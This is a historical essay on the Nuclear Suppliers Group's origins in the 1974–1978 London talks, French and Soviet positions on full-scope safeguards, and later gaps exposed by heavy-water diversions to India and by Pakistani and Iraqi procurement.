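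In 1975 the first NPT review conference gave the letters some wider recognition. In its final document, the conference noted that a number of suppliers had adopted "certain minimum, standard requirements" for safeguards. The Zangger Committee points out that the document did not mention it by name.

### France and technology

France took no part in the Committee. In March 1974, two months before the Indian test, a group of senior American officials warned that this could undo the arrangement. Other suppliers might not follow the rules if they seriously feared that France would sell listed items without safeguards to countries outside the NPT. The officials hoped to persuade France to follow the Committee's recommendations. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes their report.

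The American official Charles Van Doren told the British that the Committee's link to the NPT had made its approach unacceptable to France, according to both *Pages 14-15 from FCO 66751* (2023) and a passage that Stewart quotes. Van Doren thought in retrospect that broader wording of the conclusions might have been wiser. But the link to the NPT probably made the rules easier for the Soviet Union to accept. Moscow had helped write the treaty, was already bound by Article III.2 and wanted other countries to join.

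The list also had gaps in the hardware it covered. It included heavy water but not the plants that produce it, which the members added only in December 1978. The enrichment entry covered "each of the major items of equipment" made for the purpose but named none, so each exporting government had to decide what counted as major.

A larger omission was technology, meaning designs, know-how and training. Article III.2 covers only material and equipment, and the Committee did not go beyond it. Without safeguards, a supplier could not sell a complete reprocessing plant to a country outside the treaty, but it could sell the drawings and train the engineers to build one. The Soviet Union had given China this kind of help in the 1950s.

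The senior American officials who warned about France also proposed talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. When American and Soviet diplomats met in the autumn of 1974 to discuss export controls, the Americans found the Soviets "completely willing" to go beyond the trigger list and discuss technology.

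## The London suppliers' talks, 1974–1978

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 led American officials to reconsider export rules that covered only hardware and that France had not accepted. That autumn, in response to an American initiative, Soviet officials agreed to discuss enrichment and reprocessing technology. By November 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers had negotiated broader guidelines in London. Most of them also wanted to require full-scope safeguards of every buyer, but France, with West German support, blocked the requirement.

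### Kissinger's decision

On 3 June 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State and national security adviser, approved consultations with other suppliers on common principles for selling enrichment technology. He also backed plants run jointly by several countries, which might discourage governments from building their own. Two weeks later the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, asked him how to stop the spread of nuclear technology and what to tell Argentina and Egypt. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger evidently had no answer. He admitted that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, since India had used American heavy water.

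Kissinger's advisers told him that the lack of French cooperation was the greatest potential obstacle to effective export controls. On 12 July he and his staff discussed how to prevent further nuclear explosions in India and its immediate neighbourhood, according to a summary of the minutes in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

At a second staff meeting, on 2 August, Kissinger decided to go ahead and to begin with Moscow and Paris. He accepted that the United States had a special responsibility as a sponsor of the NPT, but he did not want Americans acting alone, "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries should share the work.

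His advisers then offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. On 7 September he chose the smaller meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage. The United States decided to invite Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

### Five points for Moscow

The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but Kissinger's advisers took it for granted that it should take part from the start. In October American officials prepared a paper for Moscow with five proposed undertakings, and in November the other invited governments received the American proposals too. Stewart gives the points as they appeared in the American invitation, which described them as only indicative:

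1. Suppliers would cooperate with states without nuclear weapons only under agreements on peaceful use.
2. IAEA safeguards would cover everything supplied and the nuclear material produced with it, for an appropriate period.
3. Suppliers would show "special restraint" in selling weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing equipment and technology.
4. Buyers would have to protect nuclear materials and facilities physically, for example against theft.
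5. Suppliers might set stringent conditions on sensitive sales to regions where these would add to the risk of conflict.

The first two points largely repeated what the Soviet Union had accepted in its letter of August 1974, but the other three were new. In the version for Moscow, the "special restraints" of the third point included full-scope safeguards and multinational ownership of plants. A country that wanted to buy an enrichment plant would therefore have had to open all its nuclear activities to inspectors.

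American officials did not know how the Soviet Union would react to being the only Communist state in a group of American allies. They planned to assure Moscow that the seven governments would be the "nucleus" of a larger group, which Soviet allies could join later.

The American ambassador, Walter Stoessel, held the talks in Moscow. According to an American issues paper in the Ford Library Museum, the Soviets were willing to discuss everything in the American proposal, including special limits on sales to the Middle East. They also wanted to discuss subjects the Americans preferred to keep separate, such as countries that had not joined the NPT and shortcomings in how the IAEA was organised. Stoessel offered to take these up elsewhere, and the Soviets reluctantly agreed.

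The Soviet officials were less sure about a conference. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had sent a note suggesting Moscow might prefer to deal with Washington alone, as it had over the trigger list. Stoessel argued that other suppliers could get round any controls that only two governments applied. The officials were noncommittal at first, but eventually Igor Morokhov, who later spoke for the Soviet delegation in London, said he personally favoured a conference.

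By 21 December 1974, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend the talks. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, including France. France and Japan had not replied.

### What France wanted

West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join the talks without France, and France was preparing to sell the technology that worried Washington most. In January 1975 Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and President Ford discussed French plans to export reprocessing plants. According to a record of that meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation* (2023), they also discussed Brazil, Argentina, Pakistan, Libya and South Korea as countries that might seek nuclear weapons.

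Ford had raised the idea of an exporters' conference with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique on 16 December. The record of their talk, also titled *Memorandum of Conversation* (2023), shows that Giscard intended to keep France outside the NPT but follow its rules. They discussed uniform rules and safeguards without a central body to license exports.

French officials feared that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel. They also worried that the other suppliers would isolate them at a conference and press them to accept policies they disliked. They thought it politically dangerous to set special conditions for unstable regions, as the fifth American point proposed. When they predicted that the talks would produce only "the least common denominator", George Vest, the State Department official in charge of the negotiations, replied that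 this was in the nature of such activities.

In March 1975, news of a West German sale to Brazil made French participation more urgent. West Germany was preparing to supply Brazil, which had refused to sign the NPT, with a package that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. Iklé raised the sale with the West German ambassador on 21 March. The ambassador gave him an informal note claiming that Bonn had obtained the "best results possible" from Brazil, according to the State Department's summary. American officials still thought the safeguards too loose. They wanted a forum for discussing such cases, and West Germany would not attend without France.

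Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, that he did not want any major supplier to be isolated. Sauvagnargues replied that France had reached the "limits of our possibilities" and asked for assurances. Kissinger gave them to the French ambassador on 18 April and then confirmed them in a letter.

He first promised that the suppliers would decide by consensus. France could therefore block any rule it disliked, and so could the Soviet Union. He also promised that decisions would not be retroactive, which protected contracts France had already signed. Finally, he promised that meetings would be informal and confidential, which reduced the risk that developing countries would accuse France of joining a cartel.

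France had also said it would not agree to create institutions to formalise any agreement. These conditions also brought in West Germany and Japan, but limited the group to rules France would accept.

### The first meetings

The seven governments met in London in April 1975. The National Security Archive dates the meeting to 25 April, but *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* dates it to 23 April. The earlier date is probably right, because Elliott and Lodal were on the National Security Council staff and wrote before the next meeting in June.

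The participants generally agreed that buyers should promise not to make any nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on what they bought, protect it physically and resell it only on the same terms. They were also willing to consult one another bilaterally about sales to unstable regions. They disagreed mainly about enrichment and reprocessing plants. France did not object to multinational ownership of these plants, but it refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of selling them. West Germany generally supported France. The other governments would not accept stricter conditions than France did, presumably because they did not want to lose sales to the French.

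The participants asked the United States to write a new paper for June. The American draft dropped full-scope safeguards and proposed four conditions that officials thought France could accept:

- The supplier and buyer would agree on where nuclear material could be reprocessed and stored.
- The buyer would need the supplier's written consent to enrich uranium to weapons grade.
- The plant would have multinational owners, and the supplier would take part in running it.
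- Any copy of the plant that the buyer built would fall under the same restrictions.

The last condition addressed a gap in the trigger list, which did not cover what a buyer learned from an imported plant. The United States was asking Iran to accept similar terms, so it wanted the other suppliers to require them too.

The archive's summary of the second meeting, *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023), describes the meeting's purpose as establishing common rules "to avoid unfair competition". On 18 and 19 June the delegates discussed the American conditions, the resale of nuclear goods, how to handle leaks, and what to say in public about the meeting.

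In mid-1975 West Germany wanted to sell the Soviet Union a reactor, which required an exemption from the CoCom restrictions. According to the State Department, President Ford approved the exemption on condition that the Soviets provide the uranium and give an assurance of peaceful use. The Soviet Union thus had to give an assurance itself while it was discussing with the United States in London which assurances to require of other buyers.

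### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

Canada, which had supplied the reactor India used to make plutonium for its test, pressed hardest for full-scope safeguards. Before the third meeting, in September 1975, British officials estimated that four of the seven suppliers supported them and that two more would go along if France did. France was the seventh, so the officials must have counted the Soviet Union among either the four supporters or the two that would follow France.

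French officials called the Canadian proposal "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". It would have made buyers accept the treaty's safeguards, indirectly enforcing a treaty that France had not signed. The officials said France was already departing from the policy of Charles de Gaulle, who had insisted on French independence in nuclear matters. They pointed out that they had tightened the safeguards on a reprocessing plant France was selling to Pakistan.

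They suggested relying instead on the "contamination principle", under which safeguards on imported goods would extend to the nuclear material produced with them. In August, British officials had considered a broader version that would also extend safeguards to any plant that handled the material. If a country put fuel from an imported reactor through its own reprocessing plant, for example, inspectors could enter that plant too.

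The French told the Americans that their approach could achieve "the practical equivalent" of the Canadian proposal. That was true only of countries whose plants all used imported goods or material, because inspectors would still have no access to plants that a government built and fuelled on its own.

American officials also doubted that the British version would work, but they thought it might be useful as a tactic. They hoped that once the French understood how far the contamination rule reached, they would find it almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards. France might then accept a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only for buyers of sensitive technology, which was close to what the United States had proposed in 1974.

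Kissinger did not want to lose French cooperation over this issue, so the United States did not get involved. He was less clear about this with the Canadians. On 15 October he had lunch in Ottawa with the prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, who complained about the influence of "crass business interests" on nuclear exports. Kissinger told him that "an effort must be made". According to the British archive's *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), Trudeau left believing he had Kissinger's full support.

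The same summary describes talks between American and British officials on 29 October, a week before the final agreement. They had a formula for paragraph 4 of the draft guidelines, which dealt with safeguards, and hoped that France would accept it and explain its position in a separate statement. They expected Canada to agree but thought Japan might refuse. They also worried that a *Financial Times* article about the secret talks would make France less likely to cooperate.

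British and American officials also discussed asking the IAEA to create a new safeguards agreement for countries that refused to join the NPT. Some doubted that this would attract any of these countries and feared that it would weaken the existing system. The Americans had serious reservations. The officials thought the suppliers were close to an agreement but could still fail to reach one.

### The guidelines of November 1975

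The delegations reached agreement on 5 November. A British account, *Pages 7-14 from FCO 66759* (2023), describes the negotiations as prolonged and delicate and credits the United States, Britain, Canada and France, but not the Soviet Union, with making concessions. The Soviet Union may have taken little part in the main dispute, or British officials may have noticed their allies' concessions more readily.

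The British compromise on full-scope safeguards satisfied nobody, and the suppliers did not adopt it. France agreed only to consider such safeguards in future. The suppliers also weakened two other American proposals, but their terms on uranium enrichment were stricter than those in the American draft.

| Subject | American proposals, 1974–1975 | Guidelines of November 1975 | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
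| Safeguards | Full-scope, for buyers of sensitive technology | On the goods supplied and the material produced with them | France, supported by West Germany |
| Ownership of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Several countries, with the supplier taking part | Suppliers encourage this but do not require it | Several governments, which the National Security Archive does not name |
| Enrichment by the buyer | Supplier's consent needed for weapons-grade uranium | Supplier's consent needed above 20 per cent | Nobody, as far as the records show |
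| Regions at risk of conflict | Stringent conditions on sensitive sales | Suppliers consult one another about sensitive cases | France |

The guidelines also called for restraint in selling sensitive technology, without defining restraint or banning any sale. Unlike the Zangger Committee's list, the London list covered know-how, so a supplier that sold the knowledge needed to run a gas centrifuge plant, for instance, had to require safeguards. The suppliers discussed dual-use goods but did not add them.

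According to the British archive's summary of a draft from the November meeting, *Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758* (2023), the Canadians and Japanese wanted the guidelines to apply to all states. The French did not want the text to mention reactors, and they and the West Germans wanted a clearer definition of the controlled processes. The French also argued for enlarging the group to maintain discipline, perhaps because they did not want to observe rules that other exporters could ignore. The summary contains no Soviet request.

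The French government approved the text at the end of November and asked for confirmation that the guidelines would apply to sales to NPT members as well as to other states, because it did not want the group to favour the treaty's members. This request helped extend the rules to more buyers, although France had opposed stricter conditions.

The guidelines did not apply to sales to the five nuclear-weapon states, so the United States and the Soviet Union could accept them without submitting their own plants to new inspections. One of Britain's aims was to keep its own nuclear status unaffected, and Stewart thinks the other nuclear powers probably had similar aims.

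In January 1976 Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines "served to close many of the loopholes" in earlier agreements. They also put the French and West Germans on record as restricting access to sensitive technology. But he acknowledged that the guidelines could not stop a country from developing a bomb with its own technology.

Elliott and Marcum, also of the National Security Council staff, reported that France had apparently decided not to export reprocessing technology in future and to reverse its planned sale to South Korea. Kissinger's promise had exempted existing contracts from the guidelines, but the United States could still oppose them bilaterally. Washington had been pressing South Korea to give up the plant since mid-1975. France also cancelled the sale to Pakistan and informed the Pakistani government in March 1977. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil.

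### Eight new members

In November 1975 the seven governments agreed to enlarge the group in stages. They gave priority to countries that had asked to join, were actual or potential suppliers, or were likely to accept the guidelines. Britain particularly wanted to include the Netherlands, its partner in the enrichment company Urenco. The Americans agreed but feared that new members would want to renegotiate the guidelines. They also feared that the Dutch would want to sell enrichment technology only to NPT members, a condition France would not accept.

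Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland joined in 1976 and 1977. Switzerland, invited in June 1976, waited to join until it had ratified the NPT. The Soviet Union now had three allies in the group, as the Americans had suggested in 1974. Together they held only four of the fifteen seats, but the group worked by consensus, so Moscow did not need a majority to protect its interests.

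The founding members also considered inviting Australia as a uranium supplier but decided against it, since they would then have had to consider South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The United States hesitated over Brazil, partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to learn about US discussions with the Brazilians. The members also discussed inviting customers from the developing world, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

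Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended the London meetings and chaired the group in 1992, remembered the meetings as stiff and formal (*The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 1993). But he thought the Cold War never seriously obstructed the group's work, because East and West had both joined to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and the group was not directed against either side.

### What Soviet officials told the British

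British diplomats chaired the London meetings and discussed them separately with the Soviet delegation. In 1976 they told Morokhov that they wanted to promote "full fuel cycle safeguards", the British term for full-scope safeguards. According to the archive's summary, *Pages 26-32 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*, Morokhov was discouraged by recent American actions and mentioned a protest about a paper on safeguards that had circulated in Vienna. He and the British also discussed the lack of American interest in full-scope safeguards. The United States had first proposed them, for buyers of sensitive technology, but Britain and the Soviet Union were now discussing how to revive the idea.

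*Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* records another conversation that year, which was also mainly about the need for full-scope safeguards. The Soviet officials doubted that some American proposals were practical and wanted parallel steps in the IAEA. The two delegations considered that suppliers might have to impose an effective embargo on buyers who refused full-scope safeguards, which both recognised would be politically difficult. They also discussed whether the IAEA could recruit enough inspectors.

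Three years after declining to meet the Zangger Committee, Soviet officials were negotiating in a group made up mostly of American allies and discussing the American position with one of them.

The Soviet government also used the talks for propaganda. The British embassy in Moscow reported that the Soviet news agency TASS had named countries that attended a meeting of the "London Club". The embassy thought this was the first explicit reference to the group in the Soviet press, according to *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*. TASS criticised the West German sale to Brazil and a French nuclear deal with South Africa, and linked resistance to non-proliferation with opponents of détente. The group's meetings were supposed to be confidential, and publicity embarrassed France and West Germany more than it did the Soviet Union.

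Full-scope safeguards would probably have done Moscow little harm, because its main customers were Eastern European allies that had already promised to accept them as members of the NPT. The rule would have put more pressure on French and West German exporters, which were selling to countries outside the treaty. Soviet officials may therefore have supported it for both non-proliferation and competitive reasons. Their consistent position over several years suggests that their support was more than a gesture, but the British records contain little about how they reached that position.

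Most of the evidence for Soviet views comes from American and British officials, who recorded what Soviet diplomats told them. These records cannot show what instructions the delegation received or whether ministries in Moscow disagreed. Strulak's account adds the view of a Soviet ally, but he published it after the Cold War, when Poland had become an active member of the revived group. Roland Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the NPT for the Soviet Union, left diaries and papers, fragments of which appear in *Избранное*, a Russian collection of his work (Timerbaev, 2023). French motives are also hard to check. The National Security Archive reported in 2014 that France had closed its nuclear records to researchers indefinitely.

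### From Ford to Carter

Enrichment and reprocessing came up again in June 1976, when the United States asked the enlarged group to support long-term restraint in selling this technology. Most members, including France, were receptive. West Germany was uncomfortable, partly because of its deal with Brazil, according to the archive's summary of Vest (1976), in *London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting*.

France and West Germany had opposed full-scope safeguards together in 1975, but they now disagreed about sales of sensitive technology. France had already begun to abandon its exports of reprocessing plants and would lose little from limits on such sales, while West Germany still had a contract to carry out.

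In October a subgroup discussed whether several countries could share reprocessing centres and place surplus plutonium under international management. It reached no clear conclusions, and many members thought the subject, including its economics, needed more study.

By the next full meeting, on 11 and 12 November, Ford had lost the presidential election to Jimmy Carter, and the American delegates said they could not make or accept proposals until the new administration took office. Britain proposed that suppliers require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, but the meeting made little progress, as its British chairman reported in *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). The members also put off publishing the guidelines until after their next meeting.

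Carter reversed Kissinger's policy and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. All fifteen governments met on 28 and 29 April 1977, a month later than planned, at the Americans' request. Full-scope safeguards had wide support in the group, but France and West Germany still opposed them. The change in American policy had increased the pressure on France, which again feared isolation and talked of withdrawing from the group or opposing further meetings, on the ground that the group had "fully achieved" its objectives. The Americans persuaded the French to stay.

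Carter was mainly concerned about reprocessing, and he no longer preferred to deal with it through the London group. His administration proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study of how countries could meet their energy needs without increasing the risk of proliferation. It would include customers as well as suppliers and take several years. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible for non-proliferation, told the British that there was opposition to another suppliers' meeting before the study had finished.

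Nye also warned that if the group published its guidelines and admitted new members, France could argue that the group's work was done. Years later he told Stewart that the study had in effect postponed the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

### Publication and the last meeting

French officials said at the end of June 1977 that they would oppose further meetings, and cited the suspicions of developing countries. They later softened this position and would not prevent an autumn meeting if the others generally wanted one, but they expected it to do more harm than good. They saw little chance of agreement on changing the guidelines or enlarging the group. They thought that even announcing a meeting would revive complaints that the suppliers were ganging up on other countries.

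The group met on 20 and 21 September and agreed to send the guidelines to the IAEA for publication. Companies needed to know the rules, and leaks had already led to criticism of the group. The State Department had been reluctant to publish a text that did not require full-scope safeguards, but it also wanted to dispel the impression that the group was a "secret cartel". The fifteen governments sent the guidelines to the IAEA in January 1978, and the agency published them in February.

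Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted the meetings to continue, though West Germany still opposed full-scope safeguards.

British and Soviet officials discussed the future of the group on 11 April 1978. The British listed full-scope safeguards and enlargement among its unfinished business. Soviet officials supported continuing the group and stressed the importance of agreeing on full-scope safeguards, according to the archive's summary of *Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098*.

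The two sides also considered a more limited agreement, under which suppliers would make no new commitments to sell trigger-list items to countries with uninspected nuclear plants. This would presumably not have affected existing contracts. They discussed meeting in early summer or in September, but the British did not expect French policy to change after that year's elections, and no meeting took place.

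Stewart attributes the halt to France and the United States. American officials thought they had pushed France as far as they could and hoped the fuel cycle study would produce a consensus on reprocessing. They also preferred to wait until after the 1980 NPT review conference, since export controls had become a sensitive subject for developing countries. Strulak puts more weight on commercial interest. He argues that some suppliers did not want stricter conditions than those of 1977, and later attempts by Eastern and Western governments to revive the group failed. These explanations are compatible, since France and West Germany had both commercial and political reasons to resist.

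Several governments required full-scope safeguards from their customers without waiting for a common rule. Strulak lists Canada as the first, in 1976, followed by Australia and Sweden in 1977. The United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia did so in 1978. West Germany, which had resisted the requirement along with France, did not adopt it until 1990.

Poland and Czechoslovakia probably did not act against Soviet wishes, but Strulak's list does not include the Soviet Union. Soviet officials had called for a rule binding all suppliers, and a supplier that imposed the condition alone risked losing sales to others that did not.

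## Soviet exports and the gaps in the rules, 1975–1992

The suppliers held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991, but they kept selling under the guidelines they had agreed. According to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, the United States began to fall behind the Soviet Union in sales of power plants and enriched fuel during these years. The Soviet Union supplied heavy water to India and Argentina under safeguards, as the rules required, but it shipped the first consignments to India before any inspection agreement existed. A West German broker later obtained Soviet heavy water with no safeguards. Pakistan and Iraq bought much of the equipment for their enrichment programmes from Western companies, often in forms that the trigger list did not cover.

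### Heavy water for India

In September 1976 India told the IAEA that it had arranged to buy 200 tonnes of heavy water from the Soviet Union for the second reactor at its Rajasthan power station. Canada had stopped all nuclear supplies to India after the 1974 test, and the United States had refused to sell it heavy water. Soviet delegates had agreed to the London guidelines ten months earlier. The guidelines clearly required safeguards on the sale, since India was outside the NPT and the amount was about 200 times the trigger list's threshold. India said the contract provided for them, but the IAEA's staff had not seen the text.

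IAEA staff drafted an inspection agreement, cleared it with the Soviet mission in Vienna and sent it to India on 27 October. India wanted instead to amend an older agreement with Canada, but Canada and the Soviet Union both opposed the change. India reported on 5 November that 40 tonnes of Soviet heavy water had arrived, and on 3 December that another 15 tonnes had. The IAEA replied to the first report that it would not accept responsibility for the water without an agreement, and that it assumed India would keep the water in storage.

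American diplomats in Vienna considered the deliveries contrary to both the Soviet letter of August 1974 and the London guidelines. Their cables, filed with *Heavy Water Supplied by USSR to India* (US Mission to the IAEA, 1976), describe a call on the Soviet ambassador, Erofeev, who gave a roundabout explanation, then admitted the deliveries and blamed the IAEA's staff for working slowly. The Americans thought this disingenuous, because Moscow could have held back the water until the agreement was in force. The Canadian ambassador in Moscow complained that he had heard only "lies and evasions" from Timerbaev, the former NPT negotiator.

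Arora, an Indian diplomat in Moscow, gave a more favorable account of Soviet conduct. He told the American embassy that Soviet negotiators had insisted on a clause against using the heavy water in a nuclear explosive, and had cited the London guidelines when India objected. The embassy did not believe that Moscow had been so strict. Arora had an interest in making the deal look proper, but he also admitted that India had resisted the restriction, so he may well have been right about the clause.

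Washington asked its embassy to raise the matter with Morokhov, the Soviet spokesman at the London talks. It wanted Moscow to suspend heavy water deliveries, seal the heavy water already in India and press for inspection of both Rajasthan reactors, since the water was likely to move between them. American officials also prepared for Moscow to bring up US fuel shipments to Euratom.

India's safeguards agreement came into force on 17 November 1977, a year after the first delivery. *The Text of the Agreement of 17 November 1977* (IAEA, INFCIRC/260, French version) extends safeguards to any installation while it holds the Soviet heavy water. Inspectors could therefore follow the water from one reactor to another, which met much of the American concern. For the first year, however, Moscow had relied on India's promise, the kind of arrangement the rules were meant to replace.

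### Sales to Argentina

Argentina was also outside the NPT when it bought Soviet heavy water for its power reactors. Its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 14 October 1981* (1982), does not state the quantity. Argentina promised not to use the water for any nuclear explosive or other military purpose, and it had to report each delivery within 30 days of receipt. Safeguards covered the reactors that used the water and any plutonium they made. Argentina could free the water from safeguards only by replacing it with an equal amount of the same or better quality, or when it had been used up or diluted. A similar agreement covered Soviet nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 8 July 1982* (1983).

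These terms satisfied the London guidelines but did not amount to full-scope safeguards, which Soviet officials had been recommending to the British since 1976. Moscow was asking other suppliers to accept a stricter condition than it applied to its own customer.

On the day Argentina signed the heavy-water agreement with the IAEA, it signed another for a plant that would make heavy water at Arroyito. The Swiss company Sulzer was the supplier, according to a companion IAEA text of 14 October 1981. The Swiss sale was also under safeguards, but it was arguably the riskier of the two, because a country with its own plant does not have to go back to the seller for more heavy water.

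### The broker's heavy water

India needed far more heavy water than it could produce. Its national auditor calculated in 1988 that Indian plants had made about 190 tonnes between 1978 and 1986. The four reactors that India kept closed to inspectors needed 600, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*. Milhollin (1988) writes in *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* that a finished reactor at Madras stood idle for almost two years because starting it with Soviet heavy water would have brought inspectors. If he is right, the safeguards on Soviet sales delayed the reactor's start by almost two years.

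Gary Milhollin was an American campaigner for stricter export controls and founded the Wisconsin Project, so the two accounts are not independent. Both also depend partly on intelligence or documents that outsiders cannot easily check. They hold that India got its uninspected heavy water through Alfred Hempel, a West German dealer whose companies bought it abroad and redirected it in transit. Milhollin's report includes these Soviet shipments:

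| Date | Soviet heavy water | Route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 1983 | About 5.6 tonnes | By truck through West Germany to Switzerland, then from Basel to Bombay with 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water | Detailed account of the trucks and the flight; Norway confirmed its own part |
| July–August 1985 | 6.8 tonnes | By air from Moscow to Zurich, then from Basel to Dubai | Swiss officials discovered the shipment, and a Soviet official later described a diversion |
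| January 1986 | 4 tonnes | Through Amsterdam to Bombay | Swiss and Dutch officials, as a Berlin newspaper reported |
| 1987 | 5 tonnes | By air from Kiev to Zurich, then to Bombay | No source given, and no established link to Hempel |

The Soviet official, Timerbaev, said that a group of companies had ordered 900, 950 and 700 kilograms, each just under the one-tonne limit that triggered controls, and then passed everything to a single company. He added that the water "went to Country X", without naming India. The three orders total only 2.55 tonnes, so there must have been others if he was describing the whole 1985 shipment.

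Timerbaev's story suggests that Soviet exporters applied the limit, but to each order separately and without finding out who was behind the companies placing them. If the exporters had ignored the limit, Hempel's customers would have had no reason to split their orders. Western officials had created the same loophole in 1959, when they proposed to exempt small lots of uranium. The 1983 shipment is harder to explain, because more than five tonnes crossed the border at once. If the later entries are correct, Moscow also failed to close the loophole after it learned of the 1985 diversion.

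The Wisconsin Project later raised its estimate for 1983 to 1989 to at least 80 tonnes of Soviet heavy water, nearly four times the total in the table. India has denied secretly importing any heavy water. When Norway asked about its own missing heavy water, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission replied that India exported heavy water and did not need Norway's, according to Down To Earth's *Absurd charge*. The auditor's figures make that a weak answer for the mid-1980s.

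Even 80 tonnes would have covered only about a fifth of the shortfall. American officials told Milhollin that Hempel had also sent India hundreds of tonnes from China, which then belonged to neither supplier group.

Norway's losses are better documented. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that a Norwegian prosecutor had confirmed the arrival of 15 tonnes in Bombay. Milhollin describes how it happened. Hempel's company had usually bought one or two tonnes a year from Norway, but in 1983 it asked for 15. The Norwegian foreign ministry approved the export on the strength of a West German import certificate and a promise of peaceful use. While the loaded aircraft was on the tarmac in Oslo, the pilot changed his destination from Frankfurt to Basel, and the control tower let him take off.

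Norway and the Soviet Union had both treated a West German importer as the final buyer. West Germany, a member of both supplier groups, then declined to investigate. It told the Swiss in 1985 that it could not compel Hempel's company to reveal where the Soviet heavy water had gone, and in 1988 it argued that its law applied only to goods that entered the country. Milhollin considers this a breach of the NPT, arguing that the company remained answerable to German authorities because it had used a German certificate to obtain the water. Bonn disagreed. Under its interpretation, a dealer could avoid German controls by keeping the goods out of Germany.

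The Christian Science Monitor's *Alleged Nuclear Exports* lists other reported West German sales, including 95 kilograms of American beryllium, a metal that can be used in warheads, which the company Degussa sent on to India in 1984 without American approval. It also reports that two other firms helped Pakistan design and build a small research reactor, which may have been too small for the trigger list.

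### Inverters for Pakistan

Pakistan turned to uranium enrichment as France was withdrawing from the sale of a reprocessing plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan had given Pakistan centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco in 1974. He returned to Pakistan the following year to run the programme and ordered equipment from companies he knew in Urenco's supply chain. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

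He needed inverters, among other things. A centrifuge's motor spins so fast that it needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the public supply, which an inverter can produce. Inverters did not count as "especially designed or prepared" because lifts and many industrial machines use them too, although only some models reach the frequencies that centrifuges need.

Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, according to files that Stewart examined. The London group was still meeting then, but it never seriously discussed controls on such "grey area" goods. One British official said that treating every order as suspect would penalise British exporters, while accepting every plausible explanation would let some goods go to weapons programmes.

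In October 1978, after officials met the manufacturer Emerson, the British government decided to require export licences for inverters. The Department of Trade agreed reluctantly, doubting that the control would stop Pakistan. It assumed officials would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be.

A British control on inverters would do little if Pakistan could order them from someone else, so British diplomats approached the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, where they believed companies made suitable inverters. They then approached six more countries that might be able to make them. They did not approach the Soviet Union, although they thought it could make inverters if it wished. Britain wanted above all to keep Pakistan from moving closer to Moscow, and a Foreign Office note warned against tempting the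 Russians to exploit the matter politically, "despite their generally tough position on non-proliferation questions". France also preferred informal approaches over a request through the group.

Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated such controls if it had kept meeting. It would at least have given the members a regular place to discuss the problem. But his evidence shows that Britain knew about the inverters while the group was active, and later avoided the group partly because the Soviet Union belonged to it. Both superpowers wanted safeguards, but they were not willing to share intelligence about a country whose allegiance they were competing for.

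In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee instead. The Committee had more members and drew less criticism from developing countries. Britain also seems to have hoped to put pressure on Switzerland, the chairman's country. The Committee's mandate did not cover dual-use goods, so the resulting controls were limited. Some governments added their own controls on dual-use items, and coverage varied by country.

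### What Iraq had bought

Iraq used the same gap on a larger scale. It was planning to make thousands of centrifuges and wanted the parts early because it feared suppliers would later refuse. To get parts for 50 prototypes, it gave drawings of individual components to four companies, two in Germany and one each in Britain and Switzerland, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*. Iraq had ordered machine tools from some of them and asked for the components as samples, ostensibly to check what the machines could produce.

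Requiring buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, as Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted in the 1970s, would not have changed anything for Iraq, an NPT member that already had them and hid its enrichment work from inspectors.

UN and IAEA inspectors began work in Iraq in April 1991 and almost immediately found evidence that export controls had failed. In *Lab-to-Lab*, Arvid Lundy, a retired specialist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, names Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States as countries where they failed, and says there were others. One of Iraq's methods was to buy foreign supplier companies outright. Lundy does not name the Soviet Union, though Iraq had less reason to look there for precision machinery.

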